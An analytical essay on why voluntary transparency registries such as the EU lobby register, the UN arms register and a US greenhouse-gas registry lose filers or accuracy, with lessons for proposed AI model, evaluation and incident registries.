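# Why voluntary transparency registries decay, and how AI model and incident registries could avoid it

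## What a transparency registry is and how its decay is measured

A transparency registry is a standing record to which organisations report set facts about themselves, so that other people can look them up and compare them. Such registries exist for lobbyists, clinical trials, arms transfers, greenhouse gases and workplace injuries, and some researchers and governments want them for artificial intelligence too. A few stay close to complete for decades. Others lose reporting organisations, keep displaying entries that went out of date years ago, or close when the money runs out. Outsiders can easily miss the decline, because a website with ten thousand entries looks much the same whether or not anyone updates them.

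*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) lists five traits shared by a group of American disclosure systems for health and safety: a legal duty to disclose, standardised information, named companies, reports at regular intervals, and the aim of reducing some risk. Even without the legal duty, the other four traits describe a decent registry. Standardised information lets readers compare companies, and regular reporting distinguishes a registry from an announcement.

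### The working parts

The EU's Transparency Register is a public list of organisations that lobby the EU's institutions. It is a useful example because the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU bodies, examined it closely in 2024. At the end of 2022, the register had more than 12,000 filers, the organisations that report to it, including companies, trade associations and charities. Each filer must state on a form who it is, which EU laws it wants to influence, how many people it has working on this and, depending on the type of lobbyist, what it spends or who funds it.

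The operator, which runs the registry, is in this case a secretariat of staff from the European Parliament, the European Commission and the Council (where the member governments meet). Together they worked the hours of about ten full-time employees in 2022. Their most laborious job is checking entries. Since 2021 the secretariat has confirmed that an applicant exists and is eligible before the entry goes online; until then, an entry appeared as soon as the applicant submitted it. Staff also review the full entries of some existing filers, on average 34% of them a year between 2019 and 2022. From 2019 to 2021 they removed about a quarter of the filers they checked, who either were ineligible or had failed to update their data. Many checks followed complaints or targeted particular groups, so that share can't be applied to the whole register, but it is a reason for some suspicion of the entries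 nobody had checked.

After the register is published, officials check its website to see whether a visitor has registered, and campaigners analyse its data. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026) introduced a tool from the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU that re-sorts the data, which the auditors had found the official site did poorly.

Registry operators differ widely in how they check and publish reports, so the number of reports submitted can differ considerably from the number users see. NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for pilots and other aviation staff, and its *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports. According to *Business Rules*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's short guide to the data, fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the database.

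A transparency registry depends on organisations to file their own entries, unlike a database that editors compile from the news. The AI Incident Database, for example, consists largely of cases that people outside the companies took from press reports. Editors can maintain such a database when companies refuse to cooperate, but they mostly find cases that the press has covered. A registry also differs from a one-off report, such as a safety document that a company publishes with a new product. The company provides that information itself, but it chooses the headings and has not promised to publish another edition.

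### Voluntary, mandatory and gated

Organisations can choose whether to file with a voluntary registry and face no penalty if they don't. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Romania had voluntary lobby registers when the European Court of Auditors compared national systems. A mandatory registry is one that organisations must file with by law, usually with a penalty if they don't. Germany has required lobbyists of its federal parliament and government to register since January 2022, and a lobbyist who deliberately fails to do so risks a fine of up to €50,000.

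Some voluntary registries have a gate, meaning a benefit that a third party withholds from anyone who has not registered. For example, no law obliges lobbyists to join the EU register, and its secretariat cannot fine anyone, but unregistered lobbyists cannot get an access pass to the Parliament or a scheduled meeting with a European Commissioner. Whether to call such a registry voluntary is partly a matter of judgment, because registration is close to compulsory for a firm that needs those meetings but was optional, at the time of the audit, for a firm content to work through junior officials.

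All these labels describe the rule, not whether people follow it. American law requires certain employers to send the workplace safety regulator a yearly summary of injuries and illnesses at each site. GAO, which audits for the US Congress, estimated in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) that 459,000 workplaces fell under the rule for 2018, and found that employers had filed for 212,000 of them. Coverage, the share of what should be in the registry that actually is in it, had risen from 35% for 2016 to 46% for 2018, but more than half the workplaces were still missing after three years of legal duty.

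Mandatory registries can also decay or fail to develop. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009) compared fifteen American disclosure policies by whether their scope, their accuracy and the public's use of them grew over time. Corporate financial reporting had improved on all three, but reporting of labour unions' finances and of workplace hazards had improved little since Congress required it. Fung, Graham and Weil found that legislators often write disclosure rules in a crisis and neglect them once the crisis is out of the news. The EU register, which no one is legally required to join, grew from about 12,000 filers at the end of 2022 to 17,269 in April 2026.

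### Four ways to fail

The most obvious failure is that filers stay away or leave. An organisation that has reported for years usually leaves by not sending its next report, and the gap may draw no comment unless the operator follows up.

Filers can also stay on a registry and practise selective disclosure, reporting the favourable facts and leaving out the others. The registration form sometimes makes this easy. Lobbyists on the EU register choose their own category, which determines what financial information they must disclose. The European Court of Auditors found that 1,207 of the 3,529 filers calling themselves NGOs or similar bodies had declared that they represented only their own or their members' interests, and so gave no details of their funding. Some of those declarations were no doubt accurate, but the auditors found no sign that the register's secretariat had systematically checked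 them for filers who joined before 2021.

A third failure is that entries go stale, which can happen even when no one is reluctant to disclose. Staff and budgets change, or a product gets a new version, and an entry that was right when it was filed becomes outdated. Registries usually guard against this with a renewal rule, under which an entry visibly lapses unless the filer confirms or updates it by a set date. EU lobbyists must update their entries every year. The secretariat's computer system sends reminders and suspends lobbyists who ignore them, and staff can then remove those lobbyists from the register. Between 2019 and 2022, the register lost an average of 990 filers a year through missed updates and failed quality checks.

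Finally, the operator can stop maintaining the registry because its funding ends or its staff move to other work. The website may stay up for years afterwards, but a reader can check whether the operator is still publishing recent documents. In 2024 the auditors criticised the EU secretariat for having no dedicated team and no rules of procedure. By late August 2026 the EU Transparency Register's *Documents* page carried rules of procedure, a budget estimate for 2027 and an annual report for 2025. These documents suggest that the register is still maintained, though they don't prove that its entries are any good.

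### The missing denominator

Calculating that a registry covers 46% of workplaces requires a denominator, which is a list or count of everything that filers should have reported. GAO built one by applying the reporting rule to US Census Bureau data on businesses. This was possible because the law specified which employers had to file and the Bureau had already counted them.

A voluntary registry usually has neither advantage. Because filing is optional, nobody has much reason to list the organisations that should file. An organisation missing from the registry might be hiding something, but it might equally be ineligible, have nothing to report, or never have heard of the registry. One partial remedy is the nil return, a statement that the filer has nothing to report for the period. It distinguishes organisations with nothing to report from those that didn't respond, but it doesn't help with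 organisations that the operator doesn't know exist.

When the number of eligible companies is unknown, people count entries instead, but the count can hide decay or make an improvement look like decay. If a registry lists 400 companies one year and 400 the next, while the number of eligible companies doubles from 500 to 1,000, coverage falls from 80% to 40% without any change in the count. If the operator deletes 100 dead entries, the count falls even though the registry has improved.

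Something similar seems to have happened in Brussels. Kergueno reports that 4,112 organisations joined the EU register in 2025, compared with hundreds a year for most of the previous decade, and attributes the increase largely to new rules that cover more organisations. Kergueno suggests that the earlier rules may have captured only a small share of lobbyists. If so, thousands were missing while the register was growing and looked healthy. Some of the newcomers may have started lobbying only recently, though, and it is hard to say how many without a count of all lobbyists.

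Researchers have the most experience measuring missing records in cancer registries, which try to record every new case in a population. *Completeness Evaluation of Adult-Population-Based Cancer Registries* (Sousa, Monjardino and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 83 studies from 31 countries. The most common method was to take an independent list of cases, such as one from hospital discharge records, and check how many of them were in the registry. The accuracy of the result depends on the quality of the list. For example, researchers found a Swedish registry of bowel cancers more than 98% complete by comparing it with the national cancer registry, which was itself incomplete.

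Another method, capture-recapture, estimates a total that nobody has counted. Suppose a registry holds 600 companies and an independent list holds 200, of which 120 (60%) are also in the registry. If the second list is a fair sample, the registry covers about 60% of all companies, and the true total is about 1,000 (600 × 200 ÷ 120). *Data quality in population-based cancer registration* reports a coverage estimate of 59% for an English registry using this method, but cautions that the figure might reflect the weaknesses of the method as much as those of the registry. The two lists have to be independent. If the same cases tend to appear on both, the method overestimates coverage. This is a concern for voluntary registries because well-known companies are probably more likely both to file and to appear on other lists.

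Decay is even harder to measure in incident registries, because there is rarely a list of unreported events. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, warns in its *Drug Adverse Event Overview* that its reports of side effects cannot be used to estimate how often those effects occur, because many events go unreported and publicity changes how many people report. A rise in reports may therefore mean more harm or just more attention. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) divided the number of reports by outside estimates of how widely patients used each drug, then compared the result with the expected rate for side effects that were already known.

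### How much of the information is usable

A registry that includes every filer can still be full of blanks and errors, so specialists assess coverage, blanks and errors separately. *Indicators of Data Quality at the Cancer Registry Zurich and Zug* measures quality by completeness, validity (whether a case recorded as having some characteristic actually has it), timeliness and comparability. Multiplying these kinds of measures together gives a rough overall figure.

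Suppose 100 companies are eligible for a hypothetical registry whose form has ten required fields, so its designers hope to collect 1,000 facts. If 70 companies file, they could supply 700 facts. If they fill in 80% of the fields, the registry has 560 answers, and if 60% of those are still correct, 336 are usable. The usable share is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.34, or about a third of the intended information, although none of the three figures looks disastrous by itself. A visitor to the website would see 70 entries, most of them largely complete, and could notice the blank fields but not the 30 missing companies or the 224 wrong answers.

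By the same calculation, getting all 100 companies to file would raise the usable share to 48% if nothing else changed. Getting 90% of the existing answers right would raise it slightly more, to 50%, even if the 30 missing companies still didn't file. Small declines also compound. If each of the three shares shrinks by a twentieth every year, which few people would notice, the usable share falls by about 14% a year and halves in four and a half years.

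This calculation treats every fact as equally valuable, so it makes the registry look better than it is if the worst-behaved organisations are the most likely to stay out. After allegations emerged in December 2022 that Qatar had unlawfully influenced members of the European Parliament, the European Court of Auditors found that an NGO caught up in the affair had co-hosted a conference on the Parliament's premises that June without being on the register. The rules at the time did not require it to register, and its absence would barely change a count of 12,000 filers.

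### Three registries for AI

Proposals and early schemes for AI registries cover three different things. The first is frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registries in which developers would enter these models before release, so that governments could see which models exist, who is responsible for them and which rules apply. As the research group Convergence Analysis points out, programmers also use "model registry" for an in-house tool that tracks versions of their own software. That tool has little in common with a national registry beyond the name.

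An evaluation registry would record structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, including who tested which version, by what method, and with what result. Readers could then compare models on the same test and notice when a developer had run a test but never released the result. An AI incident registry collects events in which an AI system caused harm and, in some schemes, near misses. It is meant to help engineers learn from failures at other companies and help regulators spot recurring faults.

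The denominator is harder to find for evaluations than for models, and hardest for incidents. Outsiders can count released frontier models fairly well because companies advertise them. Developers run many evaluations in private, so only they know how many there were. Perhaps no one, including the developers, knows the total number of incidents.

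## Why filers stay away or stop filing

An organisation has reason to file with a registry when

b + pF > c + e

Here b is the benefit of filing, p is the chance that someone notices and punishes a missing report, F is the penalty, c is the cost of preparing the report, and e is the exposure, or the harm that the published facts could do to the filer. Suppose a lobbying firm values the goodwill from registering at €2,000, would spend €3,000 on the paperwork, and expects to lose €1,000 of business when rivals read its client list. The firm will stay off a voluntary register, because the €2,000 benefit is less than the €4,000 it would lose by filing. Under a law like Germany's, with fines of up to €50,000, it should register once the chance of the full fine exceeds 4%, because the expected fine then exceeds the €2,000 difference (0.04 × 50,000 = 2,000).

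Few organisations do this calculation, and nobody can measure b or e precisely. The inequality is mainly useful for separating reasons that call for different remedies but that people tend to lump together as a lack of will. A shorter form lowers c, for example, while medical journals raised b for clinical trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. In a purely voluntary scheme pF is close to zero, so the filers with the least to gain should leave first, unless their c is also very low. Their departure may then encourage others to leave, since a government that files partly because its neighbours do has less reason to file once they stop.

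### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, hoping that openness about weapons purchases would increase trust and expose dangerous build-ups. Each year the UN asks all its members to report their imports and exports of seven kinds of heavy weapon, including tanks, warships and missiles. Governments that don't reply face no penalty.

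Between 83 and 98 governments a year reported to the UN during the 1990s, according to *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls* (Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar, 2020), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The number peaked at 124 for 2001, stayed above 110 until 2006 and then dropped. In the summer of 2022 the UN had only 37 reports for 2021, according to *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022), although the UN's online database showed 41 by September.

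Most of the governments that stopped reporting had probably been sending nil returns. These made up 59% of submissions on average in 2000–2003 and 10% for 2020. Applying those shares to the peak total in 2001 and the low in 2021 gives about 73 nil returns (0.59 × 124) and 4 (0.10 × 37), respectively. Total submissions fell by 87 and nil returns by about 69, so nil returns account for roughly four fifths of the fall. This is approximate because the first share is a four-year average and the second is for the year before the low. Using the later count of 41 gives much the same answer. Reports that listed weapons also fell, from about 51 to 33.

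This fits the inequality only in part. A government with no arms trade gains little by reporting that, but it also has nothing to expose and only a very short form to fill in. If it stops filing, either the benefit has dropped almost to nothing or the burden comes from something other than the form. Both are plausible. Before an official can sign a nil return, someone has to ask the armed forces and the customs service whether they bought anything, and in a small ministry that person probably has several other jobs.

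Since 2016 the UN has tried to reduce this work by accepting "rolling" nil returns, which stay valid for three years. According to *Submission of national reports to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2025), by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the Register, a government can file one by ticking a box if it does not intend to trade in major weapons during that time. Yet nil returns kept falling as a share of submissions, from 23% for 2014 to 14% for 2018. The true drop may have been smaller, because UNODA counted some rolling returns without naming the governments that sent them, and Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar suspected that these were missing from the website. A rolling return is also weaker evidence than an annual one, because it is partly a forecast.

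From the mid-2010s, reports from some bigger arms traders were also missing. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar could not find reports from China or the United States for 2018, from France for 2016 or 2018, or from Pakistan for 2016, 2017 or 2018. Some of these governments may have filed anyway. UNODA said that 60 governments had reported for 2017, but only 52 reports were online, so part of the apparent decline may have occurred because the operator did not publish every report it received.

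The fall from 124 to 37 reporting governments also exaggerates how much information the Register has lost about the arms trade. Twenty countries accounted for 98% of the volume of major arms exports between 2012 and 2021, and Holtom and colleagues found that half of the top exporters had reported for at least 27 of the Register's 30 years. UNODA estimates that the Register covers around 90% of the global arms trade by volume, although most UN members do not file in a typical year. But the Register was also supposed to build confidence between countries that buy few weapons, and those countries do lose useful information when a neighbour fails to file a nil return.

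### Staff, priorities and overlapping forms

Every three years a group of government experts reviews the Register. The 2022 group reported that many governments had too few people to collect the data, and that some saw no link between the Register and their own priorities, such as fighting terrorism or organised crime. It also blamed the growing number of other reports governments had to file, and said the Register's secretariat had limited capacity to encourage and help them. Understaffing and extra reports raise c, while seeing the Register as irrelevant lowers b. A small secretariat keeps p low even where being caught would embarrass a government. But government experts have some reason to blame staffing before secrecy, so exposure may matter more than they suggested.

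Filing often benefits people other than the filer. In its submission for 2007, Ukraine reported delivering tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya. Pirates seized another shipment on the same route in 2008, and investigators later concluded that at least some of the weapons sent to Kenya had ended up in South Sudan. Holtom and colleagues credit Ukraine's report with making a public debate possible. The report helped journalists, UN investigators and perhaps Kenya's neighbours, but Ukraine had to prepare it, and it drew attention to Ukraine's own customer.

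The complaint about too many forms is easier to check. By 2020 there were twelve international and regional reporting schemes on arms transfers and the laws that control them, though no government belonged to all twelve. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar compared three that cover transfers: the Register, the reports required by the Arms Trade Treaty, and an information exchange run by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Between 2016 and 2018 the number of Register reports online rose from 46 to 52, then fell to 36, while the number of governments that filed with at least one of the three stayed at 74 or 75 a year.

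Through the OSCE's exchange, governments share copies of the reports they prepare for the UN Register. For 2018, the OSCE published reports from 34 governments, but half of those governments had no report for that year on the UN's own site. Neither the effort of writing a report nor fear of exposure can explain this, since these governments had already written their reports and let the OSCE publish them. Either an official never sent the report to the UN or the UN never posted it.

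However, overlapping forms cannot explain most of the fall since 2001. Register submissions had already been dropping for years by 2015, the first year that Arms Trade Treaty reports covered. Other forms date from the early 2000s, so some of the burden is older than the treaty, but 74 governments is still 50 fewer than once filed with the Register alone. Between 2016 and 2018, 108 of the UN's 193 members sent nothing to any of the three schemes. The SIPRI finding is better evidence about the later decline, when some governments still reported, but elsewhere.

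A change to the treaty's reporting form in 2021 tested this explanation. The treaty's members added a tick-box that allows its secretariat to pass a report on to UNODA, which can treat it as a Register submission. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026), a presentation by an official of the treaty's secretariat, shows that governments used the box for 31 of their 80 treaty reports for 2021 and for 41 of 70 for 2025. Register submissions recovered over the same period. By August 2026, the count for 2021 had risen from an initial 37 to 65, and 72 governments had already reported for 2025.

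The UN's 2025 expert group found that reports passed on by the treaty's secretariat had affected submissions from regions that filed little in the 2010s, particularly Africa and Latin America and the Caribbean. But *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) also gives some credit to UNODA's outreach, including online training workshops for officials, so it is hard to say how much the tick-box achieved by itself. The tick-box also helps only if a government has already written a report for another body, and 72 filers is still far fewer than 124.

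### What a legal duty adds

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires its members to report their arms imports and exports by 31 May every year. The form closely resembles the Register's but also covers small arms. A legal duty should raise pF in the inequality, but the treaty sets no fine for a missing report. Usually the secretariat's website just lists the report as overdue, so the chance of being noticed is close to 100% but the penalty is only slight embarrassment.

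At first sight, this has not been enough. Stohl and Bramlett found that by October 2025 members had submitted 87% of the reports due for 2015 but only 69% of those due for 2023, and that 44% of members had met the 2025 deadline. The figures for the following year were lower again, with 41% of members reporting on time and 61% by late August 2026.

Late filing makes recent years look worse than they are, because governments keep sending overdue reports for years and those for older years have had more time to arrive. It is fairer to compare the share submitted by the first members' conference after each deadline, usually held in August. The table gives that share beside the latest one, both from Nijs.

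| Year covered by the report | Submitted by the first conference | Submitted by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72% | 87% |
| 2016 | 63% | 79% |
| 2017 | 54% | 75% |
| 2020 | 54% | 75% |
| 2023 | 57% | 72% |
| 2024 | 64% | 69% |
| 2025 | 61% | 61% |

The last column suggests a steady decline, but the middle column shows a sharp drop over the first two years and, if anything, a slight improvement since.

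Newer members account for much of the remaining shortfall. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) notes that by March 2026, 83% of the 61 countries due to report from the start had reported for 2024, compared with 68% of all members. That is about 51 of the 61 original countries and 26, or half, of the 52 that joined later. Many of the newer members have no established system for controlling arms transfers, so they have little to compile a report from. Reporting has lasted among the early joiners, with 49 of the 53 countries that reported for 2015 also reporting for 2023.

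At the other extreme, 23 of the 113 countries due to report by 2025 had never filed a report. Five of them, including Guinea and Grenada, were ten reports behind. Seventeen of the 23 were small island states or among the world's least developed countries, which supports the expert group's point about staff. But nine of the 50 countries that filed on time in 2025, including Sierra Leone and Palau, came from the same two groups, so poverty doesn't fully explain why countries fail to file.

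Better software has done little to help. The treaty's secretariat offers an online reporting tool, but the share of reports filed with it fell from 18% for 2018 to 8% for 2025. When the secretariat asked members why, the 20 that answered mostly said that they didn't know about the tool or preferred a document they could edit offline. Much of the work is also done before anyone opens the form. At a meeting in March 2026, Paraguay, which already has digital systems for tracing arms, described how difficult it is to combine information from different institutions and reconcile administrative records with customs data.

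States may also fail to report even when a treaty requires it. The Kinshasa Convention, a Central African agreement on small arms, came into force in 2017 and requires its members to report to the UN Register. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found that none of its eight members had done so for 2017 or 2018.

The Arms Trade Treaty also lets governments limit their exposure by showing a report only to other members. The share of reports kept private rose from 8% for 2015 to 35% for 2020 and has since settled at about 30%. Because some reports are private and others are missing, the public can read only about 48% of the reports due for 2021 (0.73 filed × 0.66 public), down from about 80% for 2015 (0.87 × 0.92). Most late reports for 2021 should have arrived by now. Some of the governments that report privately might otherwise have sent nothing, so the private option doesn't necessarily harm the treaty.

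Ten governments, including Brazil and China, kept their treaty reports for 2024 private but published a report to the UN Register for the same year, so secrecy about heavy weapons can't be the whole reason for private filing. Stohl and Bramlett wonder whether some of them would rather not publicise their trade in small arms, which they must report under the treaty but which is subject to looser rules under the Register. China's public report, for example, covered only its exports of major weapons.

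### Why reporting on small arms rose

While submissions to the Register were falling, another voluntary UN scheme gained filers. The Programme of Action on small arms, which UN members adopted in 2001, invites governments to report roughly every two years on their efforts to stop the illicit trade. The number of reports fell from 106 in 2010 to 76 in 2014, then rose to 89 in 2016 and 120 in 2018. The share of low-income countries reporting also rose, from 30% in 2014 to 53% in 2018.

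The subject is probably part of the explanation. Few countries import warships, but almost all trade in small arms regularly, and many regard illegal guns as a pressing security problem. That gives an interior ministry a reason to care about the report that it may not have for a form about tanks. Countries also reveal less in these reports, which mainly cover laws and procedures, whereas the Register covers who bought what. In 2014, UNODA removed several questions about export licensing and brokers from the programme's form, which should have made it quicker to complete.

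Governments send nearly all their reports in years when they meet to discuss the programme. They sent 3 in 2017 and 120 in 2018, for instance. A meeting gives officials a deadline and an audience. A delegation that arrives without a report may have to explain why to colleagues from other countries, which is a small penalty but more than a government risks by ignoring the Register.

None of these reasons fully explains the 2018 peak, because most of them still applied when the numbers fell. According to UNODA, 96 countries reported in 2020, 90 in 2022 and 100 in 2024. The 2024 figure especially weakens the explanation based on meetings, because it was below the 2018 peak even though governments held a major review conference that year and UNODA had organized five regional meetings to prepare for it. The programme has kept many more filers than the Register, but reporting since 2018 looks more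 like a plateau than continued growth.

### Two voluntary schemes for nanomaterials

The filers discussed so far have all been governments. Companies also have competitors to worry about. In the 2000s, British and American regulators asked companies to report voluntarily on nanomaterials, which are substances engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre, where a chemical can behave differently than it does at larger scales. The regulators wanted to know who was making these materials and what was known about their risks before deciding whether to write new rules.

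Britain's environment department ran a voluntary reporting scheme from September 2006 to September 2008 and received only about a dozen submissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. In an interim report a year later, the agency counted 29 filers and 123 reported materials. It estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had not been reported. Only four companies had agreed to join the more demanding half of the programme, which involved producing new test data.

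The pattern is close to what the inequality predicts. Filing could reveal a trade secret or give the regulator a reason to restrict a product, and a company that did not file lost nothing. Participation was lowest in the part of the programme that asked for new tests, where filing cost the most. A company might still have filed in the hope of preventing compulsory rules, which would make the threat of regulation a substitute for a penalty. But the EPA did not issue a rule requiring manufacturers and processors to report on their nanomaterials until January 2017, nine years after the voluntary programme began, so the threat was probably too distant to persuade more than a few companies.

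## How voluntary filers choose what to disclose

The companies that ignored the British and American nanomaterials schemes suffered no consequences, though one line of economic theory predicts that they would have. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers will suspect the worst of a seller who keeps quiet about quality, so nearly every seller ends up disclosing even when no law requires it. Economists call this process unravelling.

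Imagine five companies that know how clean their factories are, with scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Customers prefer cleaner companies, and they know the five scores but not which company has which. If no company publishes, customers assume each one scores 60, the average. The companies scoring 100 and 80 would do better by publishing, so they do. Customers then work out that the other three average 40, which gives the company scoring 60 a reason to publish. The last two now average 30, so the company scoring 40 publishes as well. Customers can now infer that the remaining company scores 20, even though it has published nothing.

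This process is easy to interrupt. If publishing costs a company the equivalent of 15 points, the one scoring 40 stays silent, as does the one scoring 20, because disclosing would raise its rating by only 10, from 30 to 40. *Certification Design with Common Values* recounts a 1985 result by Dye that when some sellers don't know their own quality, low-quality sellers can pass for one of them. Suppose five more companies have never measured their scores, which happen to average 60. Customers should now rate a silent company at about 51, the average of those five and the companies scoring 40 and 20 ((5 × 60 + 40 + 20) ÷ 7). The company scoring 40 is then better off staying silent, even if publishing is free.

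The theory also assumes that customers agree on what they want. Hotz and Xiao (2006) showed in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that if a product has several qualities and customers value them differently, a firm may withhold information even when disclosure is free, whether its product is good or bad. The example also assumes that each company has one true score, which it can publish or withhold but not replace with a more flattering one. The theory's prediction fails often enough that Dranove and Jin (2010) made explaining the failure one of the three main theoretical questions in their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

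The pressure to disclose depends above all on readers noticing that information is missing and thinking less of whoever withheld it. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback. People who use a registry rarely get that feedback, because they seldom learn what an absent company withheld. But journalists and investors who read disclosures for a living may be harder to fool than players in a laboratory.

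### A registry of claimed reductions

Section 1605(b) of the US Energy Policy Act of 1992 required the Department of Energy to set up a voluntary registry of greenhouse gas emissions and reductions, usually called 1605(b). The department's statistics office, the Energy Information Administration, ran it and began collecting reports in 1995. Any business, public body or household could file, and the Act allowed filers to use their entries to show what they had achieved.

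At first the registry grew. The programme's newsletter, *The Greenhouse Gas Volunteer* (Energy Information Administration, 2007), counted 108 filers for 1994, a peak of 236 for 2000 and 221 for 2005. The number of projects they reported rose from 634 to 2,379, or from about six per filer to about eleven. Turnover among filers was higher than the annual totals suggest, since 425 organisations had filed at least once by 2007 and at least 204 of them did not file for 2005.

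Filers had a lot of freedom in deciding what to count as a reduction. They could report on the whole organisation or on single projects, and compare their emissions either with a past baseline or with an estimate of what they would otherwise have emitted. Lewis (2025) writes in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* that they could even report reductions that came from changes in the market. The past baseline could be any year from 1987 to 1990 or the average of all four (University of Michigan, *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, 2007). With six possible baselines and two levels of reporting, a company could calculate twelve figures and report the best, much as an AI developer can run a test many times and publish the highest score. The company could also leave out any project that had gone badly.

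Suppose a power company emitted 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 and 11 million in 2000. It has upgraded one of its plants, and estimates that it would otherwise have emitted 11.3 million tonnes in 2000. The company can truthfully report a reduction of 300,000 tonnes, although its emissions rose by a million tonnes.

The government intended this looseness. Jay Hakes, who headed the Energy Information Administration, told Congress in 1999 that the programme was "primarily designed as a registry for claims of reductions". Its designers wanted broad participation and did not want to settle in advance how a future law should define a reduction. This approach was reasonable in 1994, when few companies had estimated their emissions and many could learn from the attempt. Some filers also reported more than they had to. By 2005, 118 of the 221 filers (53%) gave figures for their whole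 organisation, up from 39 of 108 (36%) for 1994.

### Checking the reports against fuel records

NRDC, an American environmental group, pointed out that a hundred power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects by 1999, even though the industry's total carbon dioxide emissions rose 20.3% between 1990 and 1999. But that total includes emissions from companies that never filed, so it can't show whether the filers' own emissions rose.

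Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, could check this for electric utilities because utilities must also give detailed records of their fuel use to their regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The amount of coal and gas a utility burned gives a rough estimate of its carbon dioxide emissions. Kim and Lyon compared eight years of voluntary reports with these estimates, and compared the filers with utilities that had not taken part.

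As a group, the filers reported reductions while their emissions rose over time. The utilities that stayed out of the registry cut their emissions. Participation had no significant effect on changes in a company's carbon intensity (its emissions relative to its output). In an earlier version of the study, which the University of Michigan publicised in 2007, 323 of 550 reports (59%) came from companies whose emissions had risen. Lyon said the companies were "taking advantage of lax and inconsistent reporting rules" rather than lying.

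These figures don't show that filing increased emissions. The filers tended to be large utilities facing growing demand, so their emissions might have risen anyway. In the other 41% of reports, emissions hadn't risen, and some of the projects probably did prevent emissions. But anyone who used the unravelling argument to infer that the utilities that didn't file were the worst performers would have got it backwards. Because each filer could choose its own measure, both good and bad performers could produce a favourable report, and the decision to file depended on other things, such as size and regulatory pressure.

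Kim and Lyon also found that utilities under pressure from environmental groups were less likely to take part, perhaps because those groups saw the registry as greenwash, a way for companies to look greener than they are. If so, the loose rules may have put off some honest companies too. In the filing inequality, a registry's bad reputation reduces the benefit of taking part.

### Stricter rules and a long gap

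In February 2002 President George W. Bush ordered an overhaul of the registry and promised companies transferable credits for real reductions. Companies might have used or sold these credits if the government later capped emissions. After four years of consultation and drafting, the Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) set much tighter rules.

Large emitters that wanted the government to register their reductions now had to report emissions for the entire organisation, using prescribed methods and a base period ending no earlier than 2002. The new form nearly eliminated reports on individual projects. Companies could still choose an easier tier, in which they reported reductions without registering them and gave emissions only for the relevant parts of the business. The rules also left some room for flattering reports. They measured reductions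 mainly by emissions intensity, so a growing company could register a reduction while its total emissions rose, although readers of its full report could see the total.

The agency stopped taking reports under the old rules in 2006. It planned to open the new system in the winter of 2007 but did not do so until November 2009. Filers could submit only their baseline emissions in the first round and had to wait until the next to report reductions. By the end of July 2010, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Supporting Statement Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program Survey* (2010), 52 organisations had enrolled and 34 had filed, among them General Motors, IBM and a savings bank.

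The website had worked badly, so for the second round the Energy Information Administration replaced it with a form split into 23 spreadsheet workbooks. That round opened on 6 April 2011, with reports due from July. In May the agency's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program Suspended* (2011) announced that budget cuts had forced it to suspend the registry. Companies could still send in their workbooks, but nobody would review them. Legal Planet's *Another victim of the budget deal* (2011) reported that Congress had cut the agency's whole budget by 14%. The registry was expected to cost only about $665,000 a year to run. The agency suspended it before companies' first reports of reductions under the stricter rules were due.

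The rules formally remained in place. In *Rescinding Reporting Requirements, Certification, Independent Verification, and DOE Review* (2025), the Department of Energy proposed to delete the filing deadline, the certification statement and its own duty to review reports, but to keep the methods for calculating emissions. The resulting registry would be less strict in some respects than the one Bush set out to fix.

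### Why most filers did not return

The number of filers fell by 85%, from 221 for 2005 to 34 in the first round under the new rules. The budget cut came a year later, so it can't be the reason. The registry had been fairly stable before the new rules, losing only 6% of its filers between 2000 and 2005, and the agency attributed part of that loss to a shortened final season in which it couldn't accept late reports.

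Lewis, whose think tank campaigned for years against the promised credits, argues that the elaborate rules lost their purpose in 2005, when the department decided it had no legal power to award any. Losing the credits may well have made the stricter form less attractive, but the number of reports for 2005 was only 5% lower than for 2004, even though the department had announced its decision that March. Some companies may have kept filing in the hope that a later Congress would reward them.

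The remaining possible explanations are the stricter rules, the gap of more than three years and the arrival of mandatory federal reporting. Their effects are hard to separate because all three came between the last reports under the old rules and the first under the new ones.

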